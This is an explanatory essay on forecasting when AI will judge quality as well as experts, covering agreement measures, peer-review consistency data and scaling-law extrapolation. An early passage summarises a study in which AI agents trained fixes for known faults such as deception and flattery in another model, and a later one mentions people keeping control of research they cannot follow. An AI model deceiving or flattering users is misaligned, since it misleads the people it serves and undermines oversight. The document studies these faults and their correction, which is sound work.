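# Predicting when AI will judge quality as well as experts by extending current trends

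## What the forecast claims and what it assumes

Forecasters often predict the progress of artificial intelligence by plotting how some measure of AI performance has risen and extending the line to the date when it meets a human standard. One such forecast is that, if current trends hold, AI models will soon judge the quality of research ideas, legal arguments, essays and other work as well as experts in each field do.

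In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through many steps on their own. They gave each agent a known fault in another model, such as deception or a tendency to flatter the user. The agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran the training for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people had picked the ten faults, partly because public tests could score a fix, so no agent had to decide whether deception deserved more effort than a fault that nobody yet knows how to measure.

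*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a similar division of labour at the company. As of mid-2026, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals. When running an experiment takalmost no human time, knowing which experiment to run becomes the scarce skill. The forecast concerns when models will have that skill too.

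### Quality judgement, producing and checking

Quality judgement is the ability to tell better work from worse in a field that has no quick mechanical check. A checkable task, by contrast, is one a program can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests or doing a sum with a known answer. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) observe in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that AI has advanced fastest in science where such checks exist, as with protein structures, formal proofs and computer code. Editors, reviewers and grant panels have no such check and must choose among ideas before anyone has run the experiment.

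Most fields contain both tasks whose results can be checked by a set procedure and tasks that require judgement. In research, a spreadsheet can confirm that a proposal's budget adds up, but not which of two proposals deserves the money. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals, and used the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key because there was no other source for one. In law, a clerk can verify that every case cited in a brief exists and is quoted accurately, but deciding which of two briefs argues the client's side better takes a good lawyer, and two good lawyers may disagree. In writing, software can find an essay's misspellings but has no comparable procedure for finding its weak arguments. For creative work, which also lacks such a test, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed in 1982 using independent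 judgements by people who know the field. *DesignTaste* (2026), which compares AI-generated visual design with award-winning work, cites her method as a precedent.

The word "quick" matters in the definition because outcomes often do show in the end whether a judgment was right, as when an experiment works, a court rules, or readers keep buying a book. These outcomes come late, depend partly on luck, and usually cover only the option somebody chose, since the experiment in a rejected proposal is never run.

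Judging work is also a different ability from producing it. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026), a study of how well models identify the limitations of research papers, compared six versions of one language model, the largest about fifty times the size of the smallest. Accuracy at picking the right item out of eight rose with size from 15% to 37%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the models wrote such items themselves, their scores stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 out of 1. Models can also be better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

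The popular term "research taste" blurs the distinction between judging work and producing it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try, but tests production, by measuring how closely the proposals that models write resemble what human researchers went on to publish. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes designing experiments and interpreting their results in the definition. Both usages are reasonable, but they mean that a rising "taste" score may reflect improvement in something other than telling good work from bad.

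### The machine-learning vocabulary

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. In pretraining, developers run the model on enormous amounts of existing text and adjust the parameters slightly after each prediction to improve the next one. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text.

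Pretraining alone produces a model that predicts text well but is not yet a good assistant or researcher. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A test suite can score code millions of times with little effort, but a person or program has to judge the quality of a research proposal.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and with people. When the tasks have no answer key, the scorer is often a judge model, a language model that scores or ranks work. In *InsightPro*, for instance, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two judge models grade research proposals that agents had written in 38 areas of AI research. Using such a benchmark in this forecast is somewhat circular, because its scores depend on the ability being forecast and can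 be no more trustworthy than the judge.

Two kinds of trend are easy to confuse. One relates performance to what goes into a model. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), models trained to judge scientific work reached 55.2% accuracy with 1.5 billion parameters, 68.2% with 3 billion and 72.2% with 7 billion. To get a date from those figures, a forecaster needs a separate estimate of how fast developers will build larger models or use more training compute. The other kind relates performance directly to the calendar. For example, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time, has doubled every few months. A calendar trend gives a date directly, but it combines the effects of everything that changed over the period, including more chips, better algorithms, more data and new ways of training. A forecaster can't tell from the trend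 line alone if one of these is slowing down.

### Five claims

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, calls extending lines on a graph the "bread and butter" of AI forecasting and says it works surprisingly well. Epoch AI says the method's weakness is that forecasters extend the lines that are easy to measure. The method works for quality judgement only if five assumptions are true.

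1. Researchers can measure quality judgement in the field.
2. Some trend they have measured is relevant to it.
3. That trend will reach a stated expert bar, the level of performance that counts as mastery.
4. Forecasters can calculate the date at which it does so.
5. The causes of the trend will persist until then.

A forecaster who writes "if current trends hold" has stated only the claim about persistence. The phrase covers a shortage of chips, or a training method that stops paying off. It does not cover the possibility that the line on the graph was never a line about judgement, or that it is heading for a level no expert would call mastery. The omission can be expensive. Suppose somebody gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. (That is the chance that the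 argument goes through. Models might still reach the expert bar by a route the argument missed.)

One of Anthropic's internal measurements shows how much the forecast depends on its unstated claims. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic treats the rise as an early sign that models are getting better at the judgement calls research depends on.

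One strength of this measurement is that the judge has information about what happened. But it still has to estimate how a step that nobody took would have turned out, and it belongs to the same family as the models it is grading. Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of next-step decisions. That is plausible for finding out why a training run keeps crashing, but much less obvious for deciding what a team should work on next year.

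The expert standard is the hardest part of the forecast to define. Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, and it acknowledges that this rules out a like-for-like comparison. The judge often preferred the models' suggestions on these moments, but did so only about 20% of the time on 127 others where the researcher's next move was already strong. A forecaster therefore has to say which set, or what mixture of the two, to use as the standard for parity with experts.

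A rise from 51% to 64% in five months is 2.6 percentage points a month, and a straight line at that pace would pass 90% in February 2027. Anthropic does not extrapolate this way, and there are good reasons not to. Many different curves fit two points, and a percentage cannot exceed 100. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes the general point that benchmark scores are not linear functions of time.

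The forecast assumes that current trends will persist. Anthropic concedes that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which flatten, and that more compute and data might not produce a great researcher's judgement. It considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. This is decent evidence about those capabilities, but it may not apply to ones Anthropic can't measure.

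Some forecasters state more of the steps in their reasoning, which at least lets readers see what to dispute. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently models choose experiments on a fixed problem, found fast improvement since December 2025, and fed the rate into an existing model of AI progress. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They say the result depends on the trend continuing and on the rate from their small, quickly scored tasks carrying over to research at the leading companies. They add that their test leaves out picking problems worth solving, and they call the exercise a naive extrapolation.

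The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed models and groups of people on a common scale built from technical and scientific benchmarks. It expects models to reach the level of top human performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, assuming current scaling trends continue. The lab also warns that benchmarks are designed to leave out the ambiguity of real work and the need for judgement under uncertainty. The interval doesn't reflect this limitation, because an extrapolation of benchmark scores can't account for what the benchmarks omit. Anyone who repeats the date as a forecast about quality judgement is also assuming, without defending it, that these benchmarks are relevant to judging quality.

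Erdil contrasts extrapolation with reasoning from the difficulty of a task, which considers how much computation the human brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how costly it is to obtain the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that models already do at some minimal level, but unreliable for tasks they cannot yet do. Quality judgement falls between these two categories because models have only some ability to do it. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR found that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

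### Who uses such forecasts

The people most interested in this forecast are those planning for the automation of AI research. According to Epoch AI, many experts expect full automation to speed up AI progress enormously, so planners want to know how close it is. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, and cited a technological trend that might accelerate. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, projects that "if recent trends hold", agents may match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade. AI developers monitor this capability because it could affect national security and the pace of everything else they build.

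Neither prediction mentions quality judgement, but both assume that AI will have it or a substitute for it. A system that trains its successor without people has to decide which ideas to pursue and which results to believe. It might succeed with mediocre judgement if it can run many cheap experiments. Anthropic similarly argues that most progress in AI is incremental, and that research would speed up even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person would direct far more work.

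Safety researchers have their own reason to want to know when AI will judge quality as well as experts. If automated research makes AI more capable faster than people can make it safe, they may have to automate safety research too, and much of that work can't be checked mechanically. This is why Baig and colleagues set out to test whether models can tell a good safety proposal from a poor one.

The forecasts also affect what to leave to people in the meantime. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends giving AI the "number-go-up" tasks, whose numerical results anyone can verify, while human researchers decide which numbers are worth raising and why. That division is sensible as long as models judge quality worse than experts do. A research group that expects parity in one year would organise itself differently from one that expects it in ten, and would think differently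 about how many junior researchers to train in judging quality.

Some such decisions make sense even if the forecast is wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that today's models already justify changing how researchers check, publish and credit results, and how they train newcomers. But the expectation that agents will move far ahead of people, who would then have to keep control of research they cannot follow, depends on the trend continuing.

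## How judgement is measured and what counts as mastery

Researchers usually measure quality judgement by comparing a model's verdicts with those of experts. The result depends on which measure of agreement they choose and on how well the experts agree with one another. A forecaster who misreads either can misjudge what score counts as expert-level, and so forecast the wrong date.

### Three measures of agreement

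The simplest measure is accuracy in choosing the better of two items. A judge sees two essays, picks one, and gets a point if an expert picked the same one:

accuracy = matching choices ÷ pairs judged

A judge that agrees with the expert on 70 pairs out of 100 has an accuracy of 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are included. If researchers drop the close calls, most judges score higher without having improved.

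Cohen's kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories, such as accept and reject. It removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction for chance can be large. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. They agreed on 74% of papers, but each committee accepted only about a quarter, and two committees accepting papers at random at those rates would agree 61% of the time, mostly by both rejecting. Kappa is therefore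 (0.74 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.33.

Correlation suits numerical scores. If *x* stands for the expert's scores, *y* for the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result runs from −1 to 1. Suppose an expert gives three essays 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 3, 2 and 7. The numerator is 8 and the denominator is √(8 × 14), so the correlation is about 0.76. If the judge took another point off every essay, the correlation would not change, because uniform harshness or leniency does not affect it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge model that always marks too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. Such harshness does no damage when ranking proposals, but it matters a good deal when deciding which ones pass.

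The choice of measure can also make the same experts look consistent or inconsistent. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compares 112,001 pairs of scores, each pair given by two human reviewers to the same paper. The correlation between the reviewers' rankings was only 0.18, yet 80.25% of the pairs were within two points of each other. *DeepInstructor* treats this as a flaw in correlation as a measure. It is at least as plausible that the two-point measure is the flawed one, because landing within two points is easy when most scores fall in a narrow band. Two people drawing whole numbers at random from 3 to 7 would be within two points of each other 76% of the time.

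### The agreement ceiling

Expert ratings contain noise, so even a perfect judge will sometimes disagree with them. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement any judge can reach with a given set of ratings. To calculate it, treat each expert's score as the sum of two parts:

score = quality + error

We assume that the experts are equally reliable, so their errors have the same spread, and that their errors are independent of each other and of the item's quality. We scale the scores so that each expert's scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and let *r* be the part of that variance that comes from quality. Any two experts' scores then correlate at *r*, because they have only quality in common.

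A perfect judge's scores equal true quality. If two experts' scores correlate at *r* and each expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the perfect judge's scores have a variance of *r* and a covariance of *r* with either expert's scores. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of r ÷ (√r × 1), or √r. If two experts correlate at 0.60, a perfect judge correlates with either of them at √0.60, or about 0.77.

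Averaging several experts' scores cancels some of their errors and raises the highest correlation a judge can reach with them. The mean of three experts' scores has a variance of *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ 3, which is 0.733 when *r* is 0.60. A perfect judge correlates with that mean at 0.60 ÷ (√0.60 × √0.733), or about 0.90. A fourth expert also makes errors, and so correlates with it at only 0.60 ÷ √0.733, or about 0.70.

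| Who is judging | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with the mean of three | Accuracy on pairs, one expert | Accuracy on pairs, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.60 | 0.70 | 70% | 75% |
| A perfect judge | 0.77 | 0.90 | 78% | 86% |

(The accuracy columns assume that scores follow a bell curve, in which case accuracy on random pairs is ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π.)

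Forecasters often require only that an AI judge agree with an expert as closely as experts agree with each other, which in this example means a correlation of 0.60 with one expert. This standard is low because a judge that meets it is as noisy as a single expert, and its correlation is still well below 0.77.

The same phrase can also lead researchers to use the wrong bar. Suppose they compare a judge model with the average of three experts, which is good practice, and find a correlation of 0.65. They then see that the experts correlate with one another at only 0.60 and conclude that the model has passed human level. But a fourth expert would have had a correlation of 0.70 with that same average, so the model is still worse than an expert.

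The ceiling also explains how a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Han and colleagues had 54 models and three human annotators compare 1,994 answers with a reference answer. The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.801, and four models agreed with the annotators slightly more, at up to 0.813. Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent" and wonder whether they are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying. Either is possible, but a judge with less noise than a person should produce this result. If the square-root rule roughly holds for kappa, which requires the raters to use each category about equally often, the ceiling for a perfect judge would be about 0.89.

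Both assumptions matter in practice. In the derivation, quality is whatever the experts' scores have in common. If the experts all favour fashionable topics, the formula counts that preference as quality, so a judge model's score rises if it has learned the same preference and falls if it hasn't.

The NeurIPS data suggest that reviewers' errors are not independent either. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in a typical reviewer's score was opinion that other reviewers did not share, which implies a correlation of about 0.50 between two reviewers of one paper. With three reviewers on each side, the formula then predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the two committees' average scores. The measured correlation was 0.55, possibly because reviewers on a committee discuss the papers and adopt one another's mistakes. If so, agreement among experts who have conferred overstates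 how much they know.

### How far committees agree

The 2014 result held up when the NeurIPS organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, again giving each selected paper to two committees that did not know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. About half (50.6%) of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

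Kappa for these decisions is about 0.34. This slightly overstates agreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and the calculation counts each as an agreement. Without them, kappa is about 0.31. The committees' average final scores correlated at 0.586, so a perfect judge would correlate with one committee at about 0.77.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. The organisers showed the senior reviewers of the split papers what the other committee had written and asked what they thought. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer considered the paper borderline. In 45% the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the reviewer thought the other committee had been right.

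The committees agreed much less about which papers were best. Across all the pairs, one set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.08. The numbers are small, and the committees also considered how widely a paper would interest the audience. Still, a forecast that AI will match experts at spotting exceptional ideas depends on experts agreeing about which ideas are exceptional.

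Even people who know the work intimately disagree about its quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues also describe a survey in which NeurIPS authors ranked their own submissions. Co-authors disagreed on the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. A judge model that agreed with a researcher on two pairs out of three would do as well as that researcher's co-authors.

### Checking a criterion and choosing one

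Experts agree more when they have already been told what to look for. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with a list of 10 to 30 criteria for marking the answer. Each criterion had to be true or false, cover one point, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer met it. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three judge models used the list to mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

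The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.605 on average, o4 Mini at 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. The best models had therefore matched one expert at this task by 2025. GPT-4.1's lead of 0.016 is too small to show that it was better than the experts, and it was still below the ceiling, which is about 0.77 by the square-root rule.

The models matched an expert's ability to apply a list of criteria. Under one such criterion, an answer loses marks for discussing a particular section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. Almost anyone can check whether an answer mentions the section, but knowing that it is irrelevant takes a tax specialist, who supplied that knowledge when writing the list. Another expert endorsed 93.9% of the criteria, which suggests that they are valid. However, endorsing a list is much easier than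 writing one, and the figure doesn't measure how similar a list the second expert would have written.

Experts agree far less when they must choose what matters. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023) gave two specialists in international human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each right the applicant said the state had violated, the specialists predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Across 76 case-right pairs, their highlighting agreed at an average kappa of 0.24, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56.

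Part of the disagreement came from the task itself. Agreement was lower when the court's database had left out one of the applicant's allegations, when the case concerned the right to a fair trial, which has many sub-parts, and when the statement of facts was longer. With better instructions, the two lawyers would probably have agreed more, so an agreement ceiling applies to one set of ratings made under particular instructions and is not a fixed limit on expertise. Some disagreement would remain, though, because the human rights convention is deliberately abstract and can support more than one reading. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the two lawyers sometimes picked the same facts but drew different conclusions from them.

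In a later study of the same court, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked legal experts a narrower question. They used two programs to extract passages from cases and asked the experts whether each passage supported the finding of a violation. (The disagreement in the title is between the experts and the programs.) The experts had first refined their guidelines on twelve pilot decisions. They agreed at 0.73 on one program's passages and 0.53 on the other's, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but allows more than two raters. Comparing these figures with 0.24 somewhat overstates the advantage of checking, because many of the passages were meaningless fragments and the experts rejected more than 90% of them.

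Reviewers of scientific papers also differ widely over what to criticise. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviewers chose which points to raise, and a second reviewer of the same paper raised only 25.8% of the issues the first did.

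Checking work against a stated criterion is easier than choosing the criteria, because the checker has one question to answer and knows what counts as a yes. Someone choosing the criteria has to search everything that might matter, decide what does, and weigh it. Weighing alone can produce disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence point out that NeurIPS asked reviewers to consider clarity, originality, significance and technical quality but to report a single overall score. Two reviewers could agree on all four and still score the paper differently because one cares more about originality.

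A model that matches experts at marking work against their rubrics has shown only part of quality judgement. Such a model is useful, because an expert can write a rubric once and have it applied many times. But a forecast based on rubric scores only predicts when models will be able to apply experts' standards, and predicting when they will be able to set standards requires a separate argument.

### Three expert bars

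Judging "as well as experts" could reasonably mean matching one expert, matching a panel, or predicting later outcomes better than experts do.

A model matches one expert when it agrees with other experts as well as that expert does, on the same items and against the same reference. This would justify using the model wherever one expert's opinion is enough, for example to screen applications or to act as second marker on an essay. It wouldn't justify replacing a panel of experts. Running the model three times wouldn't be equivalent to a panel either, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers, even ones built on different companies' models, repeated one another more than human reviewers did, with an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of people.

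Matching a panel is harder than matching a single expert. In the worked example, the averages of two separate three-expert panels would correlate at 0.82, so a model has to correlate with one panel at 0.82 to do as well as another panel would. A model that meets this bar could reasonably make the routine decisions that panels now make, though it would inherit any bias the experts share. Choosing a higher bar can add years to a forecast. A model that now correlates with a three-expert average at 0.60 and gains 0.05 a year has already met the misapplied bar of 0.60, but it will take two years to match a single expert and more than four to match a panel.

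"Human level" is hard to interpret when the human figure comes from a different setting than the AI's. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer that combines five AI reviews into one decision, and they describe it as performing on par with human reviewers. They tested how well it predicted decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers. It scored 0.66 on papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. The human figure, also 0.66, came from the 2021 committees of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference.

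The two scores come from different conferences, and they don't show that the human committees and the automated reviewer made opposite errors. A human committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other committee accepted and accepted 17% of those it rejected. The automated reviewer rejected 17% of accepted papers but accepted 52% of rejected ones. An editor with room for a quarter of submissions would find it far too lenient. Yamada and colleagues then used this reviewer to show that AI-written papers improve with each generation of models, so the slope of that trend depends on a reviewer that was judged equal to people on the basis of one summary number.

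Even high agreement with experts cannot show that the experts are right. Agreement between committees doesn't show that their decisions are right either. As Cortes and Lawrence observe, two committees that accepted papers for having many references would agree with each other and both be wrong. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI reviewers often disagreed with one another less than the NeurIPS committees had, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that the AI committees give a more reliable signal of a paper's quality. In *APRES*, some comparisons between different families of models also showed less agreement than a random baseline.

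Only later outcomes can show that a model judges better than the experts, and so justify letting it overrule them. Such a test depends on a good outcome measure and on how well the experts predict it. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Their separate ratings of likely impact had a slightly higher correlation (0.16), and their stated confidence in their reviews had the highest (0.25), perhaps because clear papers are easier to review and to cite. Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, quality scores correlated with citations at 0.22. The most cited of these rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

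These figures probably understate what reviewers know. Looking only at accepted papers removes most of the low scores, which weakens any correlation, and citations are a poor measure of merit. But the figures do show that it can be easy to beat experts at predicting an outcome when the experts' scores barely predict it. A model could do so here by learning which topics attract citations. Predicting a study's result before anyone has run it is a harder test to game, although it is still a different skill from judging whether the study was worth doing.

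## From training compute to a score on a particular task

Forecasting when AI will reach the expert bar requires a trend to extend. The most regular trend in machine learning relates the resources used to train a language model to its loss on unseen text. Forecasting judgement also requires predicting a task score, either from loss or directly from compute, and this prediction is much less reliable.

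### The scaling law for loss

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a formula now known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Researchers estimate the other five quantities by training many small models and fitting the formula to their losses.

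E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor can't be sure which of two synonyms a writer will choose. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on too little text. If *a* is 0.3, using ten times as many parameters halves A/N^a, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

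Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model (N) and more text (D). If the exponents on N and D are both 0.3, the best division increases each by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. The loss above E then falls by about 29%, and each further 29% reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute.

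The Chinchilla law assumes that extra text helps small and large models at the same rate, so it is most accurate near the middle of the range of model sizes used to fit it. This is a weakness in forecasting, which always concerns the largest models. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and fitted a formula called Farseer, in which the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model. For larger models and other combinations of model size and amount of text that were left out of the fit, Farseer's predictions were off by 0.50% on average, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla law. For the largest model, with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's error was 0.47%.

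A 2.68% error in loss can be large relative to the improvement still available, because much of a model's loss is irreducible. If the loss is 2.0 and the irreducible part, E, is 1.7, the error is 0.054, or 18% of the 0.3 that further training could still remove.

Farseer has nine fitted constants and the Chinchilla law has five. The extra constants helped because Li and colleagues had so many models to fit them to, but they can make predictions worse when there are few models. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, fitted formulas to the losses of the five smallest Pythia models, a public series trained in the same way, and predicted the losses of the three largest.

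| Constants in the formula | Error on the five small models | Error on the three large models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 33.4% |

The formula with two constants has no E, so its predicted loss keeps falling towards zero and was far too low for the largest model. The formula with five constants has terms that look almost identical over such a narrow range of sizes, so fitting can't separate their effects, and small irregularities in the data become large errors in predictions for larger sizes.

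A close fit to past data is weak evidence for a forecast. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that its own formula fits its training data better than a rival "mechanically", because it has three more constants. A better test is to leave the largest models out of the fit and then predict their results. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) did this at 20 times the compute used for fitting and found that no combination of formula and sampling method was best for both language models and models that match images to text.

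### How steady progress can look sudden

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to the task a forecaster cares about. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text. On average, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' rankings on six hard benchmarks. The correlation was weak partly because the models came from different developers and were trained differently after pretraining. Among models trained in similar ways, those with the same loss tend to get similar scores.

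Even then, a smooth fall in loss need not produce a smooth rise in the score. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each does so independently with the same probability. The chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the 20th power.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

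A forecaster who tested only models with a reliability of 0.80 or less would see scores close to zero and might conclude that the task was out of reach. Scoring each step separately would reveal the improvement from 0.70 to 0.80, and further improvement of this kind leads to success. On some tasks, however, the jump remains whichever measure researchers use.

Early progress in judgement can be hard to detect for a different reason. Suppose a judge has to complete a similar chain of reasoning to see which of two proposals is better, and guesses if any step fails. Half its guesses will be right, so a judge with a 12% chance of completing the chain will be 56% accurate, which a small test can't distinguish from guessing.

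### Predicting a benchmark score from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and related compute directly to accuracy. They argue that predicting loss first and then accuracy compounds the errors of the two steps. Their formula is

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. If every tenfold increase in compute halves the right-hand side, accuracy might go from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. This is an S-curve, with the fastest gains in the middle.

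They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. On one hard coding benchmark the error was 1.5 points, but scores there were so low that this was 13% of the true value. A more flexible formula had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on half of the benchmarks.

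These predictions are good, but they were made under favourable conditions. One team trained all the models, using the same recipe and the same ratio of text to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too erratic. The method therefore can't forecast scores on a task where every available model still scores near chance.

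Patel and colleagues tried a longer extrapolation and got worse results. They used early training scores from OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to predict its final scores after about 18 times as much training. A sigmoid (a symmetrical S-curve) based on compute missed by 5.5 points on average over ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, it missed by 10.5 points, although it had fitted the early scores well. A curve based on loss overestimated the final score on the same benchmark by 9.4 points. Krajewski and colleagues had an error of 3.0 points on HellaSwag, so the task is not inherently unpredictable. The difference may come from the longer extrapolation, the choice of curve, or using one partly trained model instead of a series of finished models.

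Patel and colleagues cut the average error to 2.4 points by giving the model worked solutions and measuring how well it predicted the words in them. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step in a worked solution. This measure is closer to the task than loss on web text, but no single version of it worked best in every case, and the team tested the long extrapolation on only one model.

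*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to tell.

Trends also changed with details that a forecaster might not think to check. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets looked better. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study with a slightly different set-up, and three of them showed a different pattern there. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to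 have no trend in the second study only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

The 39% figure describes the tasks and models in a single earlier study, not the share of all tasks that could ever be predicted. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. Their result is compatible with the 2.0-point error because Krajewski and colleagues controlled the recipe and left out scores near chance. But a forecaster who plots published scores for several companies' models has much less control than either group.

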